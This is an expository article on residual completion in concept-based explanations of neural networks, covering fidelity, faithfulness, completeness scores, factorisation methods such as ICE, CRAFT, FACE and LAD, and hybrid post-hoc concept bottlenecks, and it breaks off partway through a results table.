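# Residual completion in concept-based explanation: restoring a model's accuracy with an unexplained remainder

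## What residual completion is and what it guarantees

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour through concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as stripes, wheels or a hostile tone in a film review. Each concept is represented as a direction in the network's internal state, a score, or a feature learned by another network. One can use the concepts alone to approximate the internal state and run the rest of the network on it, or to reconstruct the predictions directly. The rebuilt model is usually less accurate than the original because a few concepts rarely capture all the information the network uses.

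Residual completion restores the model's accuracy by adding back what the approximation left out. This remainder is the original minus the reconstruction. Many papers call it the residual, but it is unrelated to the skip connections in residual networks such as ResNet. The completed model predicts as well as the original, but part of its computation is not described in terms of concepts. How much the concepts explain depends on how the remainder affects the output, which the completed model's accuracy does not measure.

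### The decomposition

Cutting a trained model f at some layer splits it into an encoder h before the cut and a head g after it. The encoder turns an input x into an activation a, which is a long list of numbers, and the head turns a into an output, such as one score per class. So f(x) = g(h(x)) = g(a).

A concept method computes a set of concept scores from the activation, and a decoder turns those scores back into a list of the original length. Call the result â, the reconstruction, and let r = a − â be the remainder. Then a = â + r, and therefore

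g(â + r) = g(a) = f(x).

The completed model reproduces the original output exactly on every input, because the equation only undoes a subtraction. This would hold even if one picked a random direction and named it "striped", or used no concepts at all, so that â = 0 and r = a. Full recovery of accuracy is therefore no evidence of the concepts' quality. Evidence has to come from running the model on â alone, or from changing one part and observing the output.

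Residual completion can also work on the output scores. One predictor computes class scores from the concepts, a second computes class scores from the whole activation, and the two sets of scores are added. The hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck, PCBM-h, has this form. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a related design, in which one linear layer receives both the concept scores and the activation. This is equivalent to adding the outputs of two linear layers, one for the concept scores and one for the activation, so it also amounts to using a second predictor. According to the paper, the model can keep its original performance but no longer satisfies the constraint of a concept bottleneck, which requires all information to pass through a layer of concept scores. No algebraic identity guarantees that these designs recover the original accuracy,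 and how much they recover depends on how well the second predictor is trained.

If the head is linear, the two constructions are nearly equivalent. With weights w, the output is w·â + w·r plus a constant, so the remainder contributes w·r. With a nonlinear head, the remainder's contribution is undefined until someone chooses a rule for dividing the output between the reconstruction and the remainder. For example, suppose the head multiplies two coordinates, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). Each part alone gives an output of 0, but together they give 3.

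### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the activation is a = (3, 1) and the only concept lies along the first axis. The head is linear with weights (1, −4), and the model predicts "yes" when the head's output is positive.

The reconstruction is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). The squared length of the activation is 9 + 1 = 10, and the reconstruction accounts for 9 of that, or 90%. The reconstruction contributes 3 × 1 = +3 to the output, and the remainder contributes 1 × (−4) = −4. The output is −1, so the answer is "no".

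Somebody who knew only that the concept captures 90% of the activation and pushes towards "yes" would have predicted the wrong answer, because the remainder determines the decision. The 90% is a share of squared length, which measures how big a part of the activation is, but the head can give a small part a large weight. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, measure coverage from the head's side, as the fraction of the weight vector's squared length that lies in the concept directions. Here that is 1/17, or about 6%. Both figures are correct, since one measures the concept's share of the activation and the other its share of the weights that act on it.

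### Four properties that come apart

Fidelity is how closely the reconstructed model's outputs, g(â), match the original model's. In the example, the reconstructed model gives 3 where the original gives −1, so fidelity is poor. Fidelity is always perfect after completion, so a fidelity figure is informative only if it is measured before the remainder is added back.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it captures what the model's computation depends on, rather than only matching the model's outputs (fidelity). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that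 is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case there. They also point out that inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a difference in outputs is enough to refute an explanation, but confirming one is harder because the assumption may be false.

Concept completeness is how well some predictor, not necessarily the original head, could recover the model's outputs from the concept scores alone. Attribution completeness means that the contributions of the parts, plus a baseline, add up to the output.

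Concept completeness can be perfect even when the fidelity of g(â) is poor and the new head is not faithful to the model. Suppose that in the example the second coordinate is one third of the first on every input the model meets, as it is in (3, 1). The output is then always a₁ − 4a₁/3 = −a₁/3, where a₁ is the first coordinate. A new head that multiplies the concept score by −1/3 recovers every output exactly, so concept completeness is perfect, while the fidelity of g(â) is as bad as before. The new head is still not faithful to the model, because it lowers the output as the concept score rises, although raising the first coordinate alone raises the model's output. If the first coordinate goes from 3 to 4 while the second stays at 1, the model's output goes from −1 to 0, but the new head predicts −4/3. The prediction is wrong because the new head relies on a correlation between the concept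 and the remainder, which the intervention breaks.

A partial explanation can also be faithful as far as it goes and still predict the output badly. "The concept contributes +3" is true of the linear head, but the output is −1. Attribution completeness holds because +3, −4 and the baseline of 0 add up to exactly −1, whether or not the part contributing −4 has a name.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that nobody should expect strict faithfulness, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information and will differ from it on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, assessed by model and task or by region of the input space. Residual completion suits that proposal because one can compute the remainder r for each input separately. An explanation may be good enough for the pictures on which r hardly changes the output and useless for the others.

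### Completeness as an aim and as a score

The word "completeness" entered this literature with a broader meaning. In their survey *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge explanations by their interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, which requires simple descriptions in a vocabulary that means something to that person. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation in a neural network is a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody can use it. The descriptions that people follow most easily often have little predictive power. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a method along the whole curve between these two extremes, not at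 a single point.

Residual completion is hard to place on that curve. Judged by its outputs, the completed model is at the complete end. But the remainder is raw numbers, much like the list of parameters, so a person who has the concept scores can predict the model's output no better than before. The survey also calls it unethical to offer a simplified description to raise trust when users cannot understand its limits. Quoting the restored accuracy beside a list of concepts would come close to that, unless the reader is also told how much of the output came from the remainder.

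The narrower meaning, the one in use here for concept completeness, goes back to Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They turned it into a score:

(best accuracy from the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the model − chance accuracy).

Computing the numerator involves training a small network with 500 hidden units to map the concept scores back into the activation space, then applying the model's own head to the result. A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they do as well as the model.

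In their motivating example, the input is a row of independent coin flips, each flip is a concept, and the model outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all the flips but one can only guess, so the completeness score of those concepts is 0. Adding the last flip raises the score to 1. With a hundred flips, ninety-nine named concepts would explain nothing by this measure, and adding a remainder as small as one flip would settle every answer.

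Completeness scores on real data can be high. Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive in tone, from a film-review classifier with an accuracy of about 0.9, and obtained a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 0.5, this means the concepts alone reach an accuracy of roughly 0.89. But the score depends only on how often each predictor matches the correct labels, not on how often the two agree. Two classifiers that are right 90% and 89% of the time could in principle disagree on about a fifth of the reviews. Nothing suggests that these two did, but the score doesn't rule it out.

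In the same experiment, the researchers also added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction started at 0.516. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from the most bluntly negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from the most enthusiastic one. Because this test intervenes on the input, it is more direct evidence and bears on faithfulness in a way that the score of 0.97 does not, even if the added phrases contain words besides the ones that define the concept. Yeh and colleagues also point out that if the discovered concepts make no coherent sense to people and completeness is still very high, the network's predictions may depend on properties that are hard to explain at all.

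### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Many concept methods fit their reconstruction by making the distance between a and â small. It would be convenient if that took care of everything else, and up to a point it does. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove the chain

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

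Each error is a root mean squared distance over a set of inputs. Reconstruction error is the distance between a and â, and fidelity error is the distance between f(x) and g(â). Model completeness error is the distance between f(x) and the best prediction any head could make from the concept scores, so it is concept completeness expressed as an error. Its reference is the model's own outputs, whereas the 2019 score uses labels. The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and then applying g is one such head, so the best head does at least as well.

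The second inequality uses L, the Lipschitz constant of the head. If the activation moves by some distance, the output moves by at most L times that distance. For a linear head with a single output, L is the length of the weight vector. For a linear head with many outputs, L is the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. For a deep head, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid but often very loose upper bound on L.

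In the two-dimensional example, the weight vector has length √17, about 4.12, and the reconstruction error is 1. The theorem therefore allows a fidelity error of up to 4.12, and the actual error is 4. The error is close to the worst case because the remainder points almost exactly along the direction to which the head is most sensitive. It therefore matters how often remainders align this way in real networks.

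Kůr and colleagues checked this on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They cut the network in two places, before the final layer and after the last residual stage, where the activation still has separate values for 49 locations in the image. At each cut they fitted five kinds of concept decomposition with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 images, fitted on half and measured on the other half. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound before the final layer (0.250 to 0.270) and about a tenth after the last residual stage (0.092 to 0.106). Neither the method nor the number of concepts made much difference.

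They trace the slack to two causes. The remainder was spread over many directions, most of which the head amplifies much less than the direction it amplifies most. This accounts for a factor of about 0.26, compared with 0.97 in the two-dimensional example. At the earlier cut, the head also averages over the 49 locations, where errors partly cancel, and this contributes a further factor of about 0.38. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.38 gives the tenth.

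So the remainders in ResNet-50 caused far less error than remainders of that size could have, but the error was still large. For the four methods with linear or affine decoders, the fidelity error on the score of the predicted class was around 6, and a shift of 6 between two class scores changes the odds between the classes by a factor of about 400. This is unsurprising with at most 50 concepts for a thousand classes. When Kůr and colleagues trained new heads on the concept scores, the error fell by at most about 9%, which suggests that the concepts lacked the missing information and that the original head was not the cause. A better head might exist, so this result gives only an upper bound on model completeness error.

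A bound of this kind only limits how large the error can be, so lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the error. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the reconstruction (3, 0) with (1, 1) doubles the distance to (3, 1), from 1 to 2. The output becomes 1 − 4 = −3, which differs from the true output of −1 by 2, while the output from the closer reconstruction differed by 4.

A similar result appears in research on language models that uses the phrase "residual completion" for another purpose. Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity*, study sparse attention, which saves computation by calculating attention exactly for only a few of the earlier words in a text. Completion in their sense estimates what the skipped words would have contributed. The method involves no concepts, but it also combines an exact part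 with an estimate of what was left out. At one layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, on a legal summarisation task, a learned estimator brought the layer's output clearly closer to that of full attention. But the model's final predictions moved further from those of the full model, with a divergence about 4.6% greater than with no completion. Restoring exact attention at the same layer reduced the divergence by about 4.7%.

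This result shows that the effect can occur, but does not establish how often. Of 36 single-layer interventions in the screen, 26 reliably improved the local reconstruction, five of those reliably worsened the final output, and two survived a correction for multiple testing. On fresh texts, the local improvement at the layer just described depends on how it is averaged. The contrast between the estimate and the exact restoration is still useful for concept-based models, because the identity g(â + r) = f(x) holds only for the true remainder. The fidelity of a trained substitute has to be measured at the final output, since a good fit at the layer where it enters is not enough to establish it.

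### Contributions that add up

Many concept explanations end in a list of contributions: so much of this class score from the wheels, so much from the windows. Kůr and colleagues consider three common ways to compute such a list. Insertion starts from a state in which all concept scores are zero and adds one concept. Occlusion starts from the full set and removes one. Gradient-times-input multiplies the value of a concept by the sensitivity of the output to it. In each case the contributions, plus the output at zero as a baseline, ought to sum to the model's output. The gap between the sum and the output is the attribution error, and it obeys

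attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

Additivity error measures how far the contributions are from summing to the reconstructed model's output. Fidelity error is the distance from the reconstructed model to the original. If the decoder and the head are both linear up to a constant, all three rules give the same contributions and the additivity error vanishes, but the full fidelity error remains. In the two-dimensional example, the concept contributes 3 and the baseline is 0, so their sum matches the reconstructed model's output of 3, while the original model outputs −1. On ResNet-50, the four methods whose decoders are linear up to a constant had additivity errors below 0.00002 and fidelity errors of about 6.

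With a nonlinear decoder, the attribution rules no longer agree. At 50 concepts, the additivity error reached about 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion, while gradient-times-input stayed at or below 0.25 throughout. Kůr and colleagues also prove a bound for this case from the curvature of the decoded head, but it exceeded the actual attribution error by two to three orders of magnitude, too much to certify anything in practice. The fidelity and additivity errors can also partly cancel. For occlusion, the attribution error was sometimes lower than the fidelity error, so the contributions summed to a value closer to the original output than the reconstructed model's own output was, even though they misdescribed the reconstructed model.

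One way to make the sum exact for a linear head is to treat the remainder as another concept, as Vielhaben and colleagues do in their method for image classifiers. Each concept is a set of directions in the activation space, and whatever lies at right angles to all of them counts as one further concept. Every activation is then the sum of its parts along these concepts, and their contributions add up to the class score, apart from the head's constant term. In the framework of Kůr and colleagues, the reconstruction error is zero, so the fidelity error and model completeness error are also zero for the named concepts and the remainder taken together.

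How much the named concepts account for is a separate choice. In their worked example, a photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until these cover half of the squared length of the weight vector, though the sum would have been just as exact if they had stopped at a tenth. The concepts look like windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tires, and all of them count toward "police van". Only the remainder, which covers mainly the background, counts against it.

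## Factorised activations: the same accuracy, different explanations

Many methods for explaining image classifiers find their concepts by factorising activations. They collect the activations for many images of one class in a large table and approximate that table as the product of two much smaller ones. One contains the concept directions, and the other shows how strongly each concept is present in each image. To check the result, researchers run the classifier's head on the product. The predictions usually stay the same, even when two methods disagree about which concepts matter.

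### How the factorisation works

Suppose there are n images, and the activation for each is a list of p numbers. Written as rows, these lists form a matrix A. In many image classifiers none of the numbers is negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero. For a chosen number of concepts r, often 25, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds an n × r matrix U and a p × r matrix W, neither with negative entries, that minimise

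½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U holds one image's concept coefficients. Concepts can add to each other but cannot cancel, which tends to produce parts of objects.

The reconstruction is UWᵀ and the remainder is A − UWᵀ. In most of the networks below, the head averages the activation over image locations and then applies a single linear layer. Running the head on UWᵀ leaves out the remainder, so this test can fail.

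### Four ways to choose the factors

ICE, CRAFT, FACE and LAD keep the encoder and the head fixed. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) factorises feature maps, in which every image location has its own activation, and learns both U and W by minimising the reconstruction error. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) has the same objective but works on square crops of the images, and can factorise again to split a concept into sub-concepts. It ranks concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure the share of the variation in the output that is due to each concept when the coefficients vary.

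Neither method uses the head while fitting. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, keep CRAFT's crops and ranking but add the head's predictions to the objective:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q).

Here p is the set of class probabilities the head computes from A, and q is the set it computes from UWᵀ. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are equal and grows when q gives a low probability to a class that is likely under p. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

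All three methods return concepts without names, so a person has to look at example images and guess what "factor 7" is. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) presents Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts from the names. A language model writes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The researchers then draw a small red circle at each cell of a grid over the image, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores how well each circled image fits each phrase. These scores become the coefficient matrix. LAD keeps them fixed and learns only the directions W, again by minimising the reconstruction error.

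For a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the coefficients that best reconstruct the activation. It doesn't use CLIP at this stage, so the label "maple neck" stays with whichever direction best matched CLIP's scores for those words on the fitting images. If those scores reflected the guitar's body instead, the label would be wrong and the reconstruction error would not reveal it.

### Insertion and deletion

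Akash and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using the ResNet34 image classifier and 25 concepts per class. Agreement is the fraction of images for which the reconstruction gives the same top class as the original activation. The other two scores depend on how each method ranks its concepts.

Deletion sets the coefficients of the most important concept to zero, then those of the top two, and so on, and runs the head on the result each time. Bhusal and colleagues define the score as the sum of the accuracy lost over all r steps, divided by r + 1. Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in order of importance. Its score is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by r. If accuracy is zero with no concepts, 25 concepts can score at most 0.962 on deletion and 0.980 on insertion.

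| Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |

ICE and FACE differ by 0.001 in agreement and by almost 0.4 in deletion. Under the formula above, ICE's reconstructions still gave the right class for about 43% of images, averaged over the 25 deletion steps, and FACE's for about 2%.

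Suppose, for example, that the head predicts a class whenever a₁ + a₂ − 1 is positive, and the activation is (2, 2). One factorisation uses the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) with coefficients 2 and 0, and another uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients 2 and 2. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so there is no remainder. Deleting the top concept from the first factorisation leaves (0, 0), and the head no longer predicts the class. Deleting either concept from the second leaves a score of 1, so the head still predicts the class. The deletion scores are 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second, while both insertion scores are 0.75.

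Both factorisations describe the head correctly. The second scores lower because it divides the evidence between two concepts, either of which is enough. A low deletion score may mean that the ranking is wrong, or only that the evidence is spread out. In Bhusal and colleagues' ImageNet comparison on the same architecture, ICE, CRAFT and FACE rank in the same order, from lowest to highest, on deletion (0.484, 0.752 and 0.891) and on the Gini index (0.537, 0.835 and 0.895), which measures how far importance is concentrated in a few concepts.

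Akash and colleagues report that going from 10 to 100 concepts raises LAD's insertion score from 0.941 to 0.992 and its deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956. But the highest possible scores also rise, from 0.950 to 0.995 for insertion and from 0.909 to 0.990 for deletion. Several of LAD's scores level off at 0.980, which suggests that they follow the formulas above. If they do, most of the improvement comes from the formulas. The reconstruction error fell by only about 6%.

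In the convolutional networks, these tests run the head on the reconstruction without adding the remainder back, so they show which concepts support the reconstructed model's prediction. The original model might still make the same prediction without those concepts, depending on how much the remainder contributes.

Akash and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with a vision transformer. The network keeps a separate activation for each patch of the image, plus a "class token" that gathers information from the patches, and the head uses only the class token. They rebuilt the patch activations from named concepts but left the class token unchanged. Agreement and insertion were both 0.98, and deletion was 0.02. Because the class token already carried information from the original image, it worked like a remainder added back to the reconstruction, and removing concepts hardly affected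 the prediction. The insertion score is equally uninformative here, because the class token could support the right answer before any concepts were inserted. The concept maps were also poor. For example, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. Akash and colleagues present this as a negative result.

### What the language anchor contributes

To test whether the names affect the explanations, Akash and colleagues let the method learn its coefficients from the data, which turns LAD into ordinary NMF on the same activations. Agreement stayed at 1.000 and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507, close to ICE's score. They conclude that the language changes which directions the method finds, as well as providing their labels.

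The experiment shows that the fixed coefficients change the directions, but not that the words are right, because it removes the language and lets the coefficients vary at the same time. Fixed coefficients made from unrelated phrases would separate the two effects, much as random concept banks do for concept bottlenecks.

LAD's ranking also varies with the network and the images. On ResNeXt-50, FACE has the higher deletion score, 0.961 to LAD's 0.867. On the lightweight MobileNetV3-Large, LAD scores 0.946 and FACE 0.781, and agreement for FACE's reconstructions drops to 0.856. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD has perfect agreement and an insertion score of 0.980, but its deletion score is 0.418, still the best of the three methods tested. Most of the named concepts fell on the lesion's border or the surrounding skin. Akash and colleagues think the evidence inside the lesion remained after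 the deletions, and they warn against reading the concepts as complete clinical reasoning.

### Close reconstructions with different predictions

Bhusal and colleagues begin their argument for the penalty in FACE with a linear head. If the reconstruction differs from the activation by δ, the class scores shift by the weight matrix times δ, and converting the scores to probabilities can magnify the shift. For example, an error of length 0.1 in a direction with a gain of 20 changes the difference between two class scores by 2, which multiplies the odds between those classes by about 7. They conclude that a low reconstruction error gives no control over the predictions. That is too strong for any particular head, because its Lipschitz constant limits how much a given error can change the predictions, but the limit may be too loose to help.

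Their measurements support the weaker claim. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods (0.296, compared with 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE) but the highest divergence from the original predictions (0.359, compared with 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE). They also found that, for images of the class "train" that the classifier originally got right, only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct answer. For English springers, ICE and CRAFT preserved the top class but changed the probabilities substantially.

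The penalty applies directly to the predictions. Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities to at most √(2 · KL), so a small KL divergence guarantees similar probabilities.

It is less clear how much of FACE's advantage comes from the penalty. In a sweep over its strength, the mean divergence was 0.302 both at λ = 10⁻⁵, the value used for ImageNet, and at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty has practically no weight. Stronger penalties made the divergence worse, which Bhusal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of matching probabilities over a thousand classes. However, they report that a small penalty improved insertion and deletion scores, and replacing the divergence with the squared error of the class scores lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. The starting values of the optimisation can also have a large effect.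 For the class "golf", with the same objective, the deletion score was 0.39 from random starting values and 0.92 from values computed by decomposing the activations.

When many layers follow the reconstruction, a closer fit can even make the final output worse. This happened in sparse-attention experiments by Hoshi and colleagues, which were not about explanation. Besides the learned estimator described earlier, they tested one that needs no training. At one layer, this estimator brought the attention output closer to that of full attention but increased the divergence of the final predictions by about 0.9%. Exact attention at the same layer reduced the divergence by about 3.1%.

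The local error was still useful for finding bad estimates. Hoshi and colleagues switched the estimators off at layers where they had made the local output worse on separate calibration texts. This improved the final predictions in 11 of 12 comparisons with the unmodified estimators. Compared with using no estimator, the repaired models were better in three cases and worse in five, and the other four were inconclusive. A concept method could likewise use reconstruction error to reject bad factorisations, though not to choose among good ones.

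### Counting the remainder as a concept

Vielhaben and colleagues' multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), described earlier, avoids the mismatch for a linear head by counting the remainder as one more concept. To find the other concepts, MCD groups the activations at individual image locations so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace. It then finds a basis for each subspace using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions of greatest variation. The remainder is the part of the activation in the orthogonal complement, the space at right angles to every concept subspace.

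*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps this decomposition but changes how it finds the concepts. Its method, HU-MCD, cuts images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which is good at outlining objects and their parts. HU-MCD then groups the segments by their activations, masking the rest of the image inside the network so that no artificial background colour affects the result.

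A study with 41 people compared both versions, MCD and HU-MCD, with ACE, an older method that clusters image segments. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and had to match it to one of five groups of examples. They chose correctly 70.24% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.93% with ACE and 31.22% with MCD. Guessing would give 20%. Although MCD's contributions add up exactly, participants had great difficulty telling its concepts apart.

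In an illustration of the method, Grobrügge and colleagues give a completeness of 0.66, so the complement holds the other 34%. This is a share of the squared length of the class's weight vector, and it is a poor guide to how much the complement contributes to the class score for any one image. Suppose the weights are 0.81 along a concept and 0.58 along the complement, which roughly matches this split. If the activation is 3 along the concept and 1 along the complement, the complement supplies about 19% of the class score. If the two activations are swapped, it supplies 68%. If one contribution is positive and the other negative, a percentage no longer makes sense.

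Even the complement's exact contribution to one class score can mislead. If it adds 4 to the score for "police van" but also adds 4 to every other class score, it has no effect on the decision. To know whether the complement decided the prediction for an image, a reader needs its contribution to the difference between the scores of the top two classes for that image.

Grobrügge and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests that do not settle this. They masked or revealed image segments in order of relevance, but left out the segments that align best with the complement, assuming that these carry little conceptual significance. The complement may still matter to the classifier without matching any concept, and this needs testing because the complement holds a third of the weights.

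### A simpler surrogate

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that the field had been measuring faithfulness badly. A user sees concept scores and importances. To check whether these account for the output, researchers need a surrogate, a rule that turns the explanation back into a prediction. ICE's own evaluation rebuilds the activation and runs the model's head on it, which is far more computation than a person could do mentally, and it never uses the importances. The paper's measure, SURF, instead multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results for each class. It then compares all the class scores and probabilities with the model's.

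They first checked the measures on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object categories in Caltech-101. A perfect explanation uses the head's weight vectors as concept directions and their lengths as importances. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, ICE's evaluation still gave a perfect score. SURF's probability error, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, rose from 0 to 0.862. The top class was still right 97.5% of the time, so measuring only top-class agreement would have missed most of the damage.

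They then evaluated seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. These are the results for five of them, including sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary:

| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

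ICE's explanation gives the right class almost every time but misplaces about 63% of the probability. With the complement included, MCD's sum would match the model's class scores exactly, so its error of 0.426 comes from leaving the complement out. Kumar and Ahuja say that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD achieve completeness only by including residuals that nobody can interpret or show to a user in an explanation.

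The quality of the concepts is only one source of these errors. Most of the methods find concepts using images of a single class, but SURF also applies those concepts to images of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main cause of the errors. Someone who only wants to know why the model recognises police vans may not need the concepts to work on pictures of cats. Part of CRAFT's error may also come from its importance scores, because a Sobol index is a share of variance, which has no sign and is not in the units of a class score.

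Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because setting a concept to zero may not remove it without disturbing others, and because the altered input may be unlike anything in the network's training data, which would make the network's behaviour unpredictable. The second objection is strong when researchers delete pixels, as Grobrügge and colleagues do. It is weaker for the scores of ICE, CRAFT, FACE and LAD on convolutional networks, because only averaging and a linear layer follow the deletion, and these behave the same way on any input.

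The choice of test can change which method looks better. HU-MCD beat MCD on Grobrügge and colleagues' deletion test, but on SURF it was ahead only when both methods used few concepts, and MCD overtook it as the number grew. FACE and LAD had the highest deletion scores on ImageNet, but Kumar and Ahuja did not evaluate them, so it is unknown whether these methods would also do well when a reader has only the concept scores and importances.

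## Hybrid post-hoc concept bottlenecks: a second predictor restores the accuracy

The methods in the previous section keep the classifier's original head, so a reader has to trust that the concept scores and importances account for its output. A post-hoc concept bottleneck replaces that head with a new one that receives only the concept scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of those scores, and a reader can check every term.

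A post-hoc concept bottleneck is usually less accurate than the original model. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) therefore also proposes a hybrid, PCBM-h, in which a second predictor takes the whole activation as input and adds its own class scores to the bottleneck's. The second predictor recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it would do so with almost any set of concepts.

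### Building the bottleneck

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to avoid two drawbacks of the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models need concept labels for every training image, and they are often less accurate than an unrestricted network. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) starts from an already trained network and keeps everything up to the last hidden layer, whose activation a is the image's embedding.

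The first step is to find a vector for each concept. For stripes, for example, one takes 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, computes their embeddings, and trains a linear support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary. The images can come from a dataset other than the network's training data. Where nobody had labelled suitable images, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP, whose text and image encoders share one space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the vector. They drew the words from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* lists other options, including taking the difference between the mean activations of images with and without the concept, or factorising the activations and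 naming the factors afterwards.

The second step gives each image a score for each concept vector c:

s = (a · c) / ‖c‖².

An embedding of (3, 1) has scores of 2 on the vector (1, 1) and 3 on the vector (1, 0). Multiplying each vector by its score and adding the results gives (5, 2), not (3, 1), because the two vectors overlap and the shared part counts twice. So the scores do not reconstruct the embedding. The remainder in this method is a difference between class scores.

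The third step trains a linear predictor from the concept scores to the classes. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so each class depends on few concepts. The explanation is the list of the largest weights. For a model that classifies skin lesions, the concepts that counted most towards "malignant" were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for.

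### Adding a predictor on the whole embedding

If the concept bank (the set of concept vectors) lacks something the task needs, the PCBM cannot use it. PCBM-h therefore freezes the concept vectors and the concept predictor g, and trains a second linear predictor r on the embedding to minimise the average of

loss(g(s) + r(a), y),

where y is the correct label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call r the residual predictor. They trained it for ten passes through the data with a mild penalty on its squared weights. Because g is frozen, the concept weights are exactly the same in the PCBM and the PCBM-h, and deleting r gives back the PCBM.

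The residual predictor learns from the labels rather than from the original model's outputs. It substitutes for the remainder, but the hybrid may still disagree with the original model on individual images.

The idea comes from semiparametric statistics, where a model has one part with a few parameters and another part of unrestricted form. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a 2004 textbook by Härdle and colleagues as their inspiration. Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already used the same idea to make predictions easier to interpret. Their model has the form

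outcome = h(readable variables) + r(other variables) + noise,

where h is simple, for example a weighted sum, and r can be any function of a low-dimensional summary of the other variables. They call r an "uninterpretable residual". Their example is the length of a patient's stay in intensive care after heart surgery. Doctors already use risk scores that add up points for age, diabetes, high blood pressure and so on, but a hospital's records contain many more variables that matter. By looking at r, a doctor can find the patients for whom the simple model and the more accurate one differ.

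The two parts of that model take different variables as input, but both parts of PCBM-h take the same embedding, which makes its concept weights much harder to interpret. The design remains a standard reference point. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, describes it alongside other hybrids in which information can bypass the concepts.

### How much accuracy returns

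Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both versions on six image tasks. The last column below is the share of the gap between the original model and the PCBM that the hybrid closes.

| Dataset | Original | Concepts only | Hybrid | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects in scenes) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 93% |
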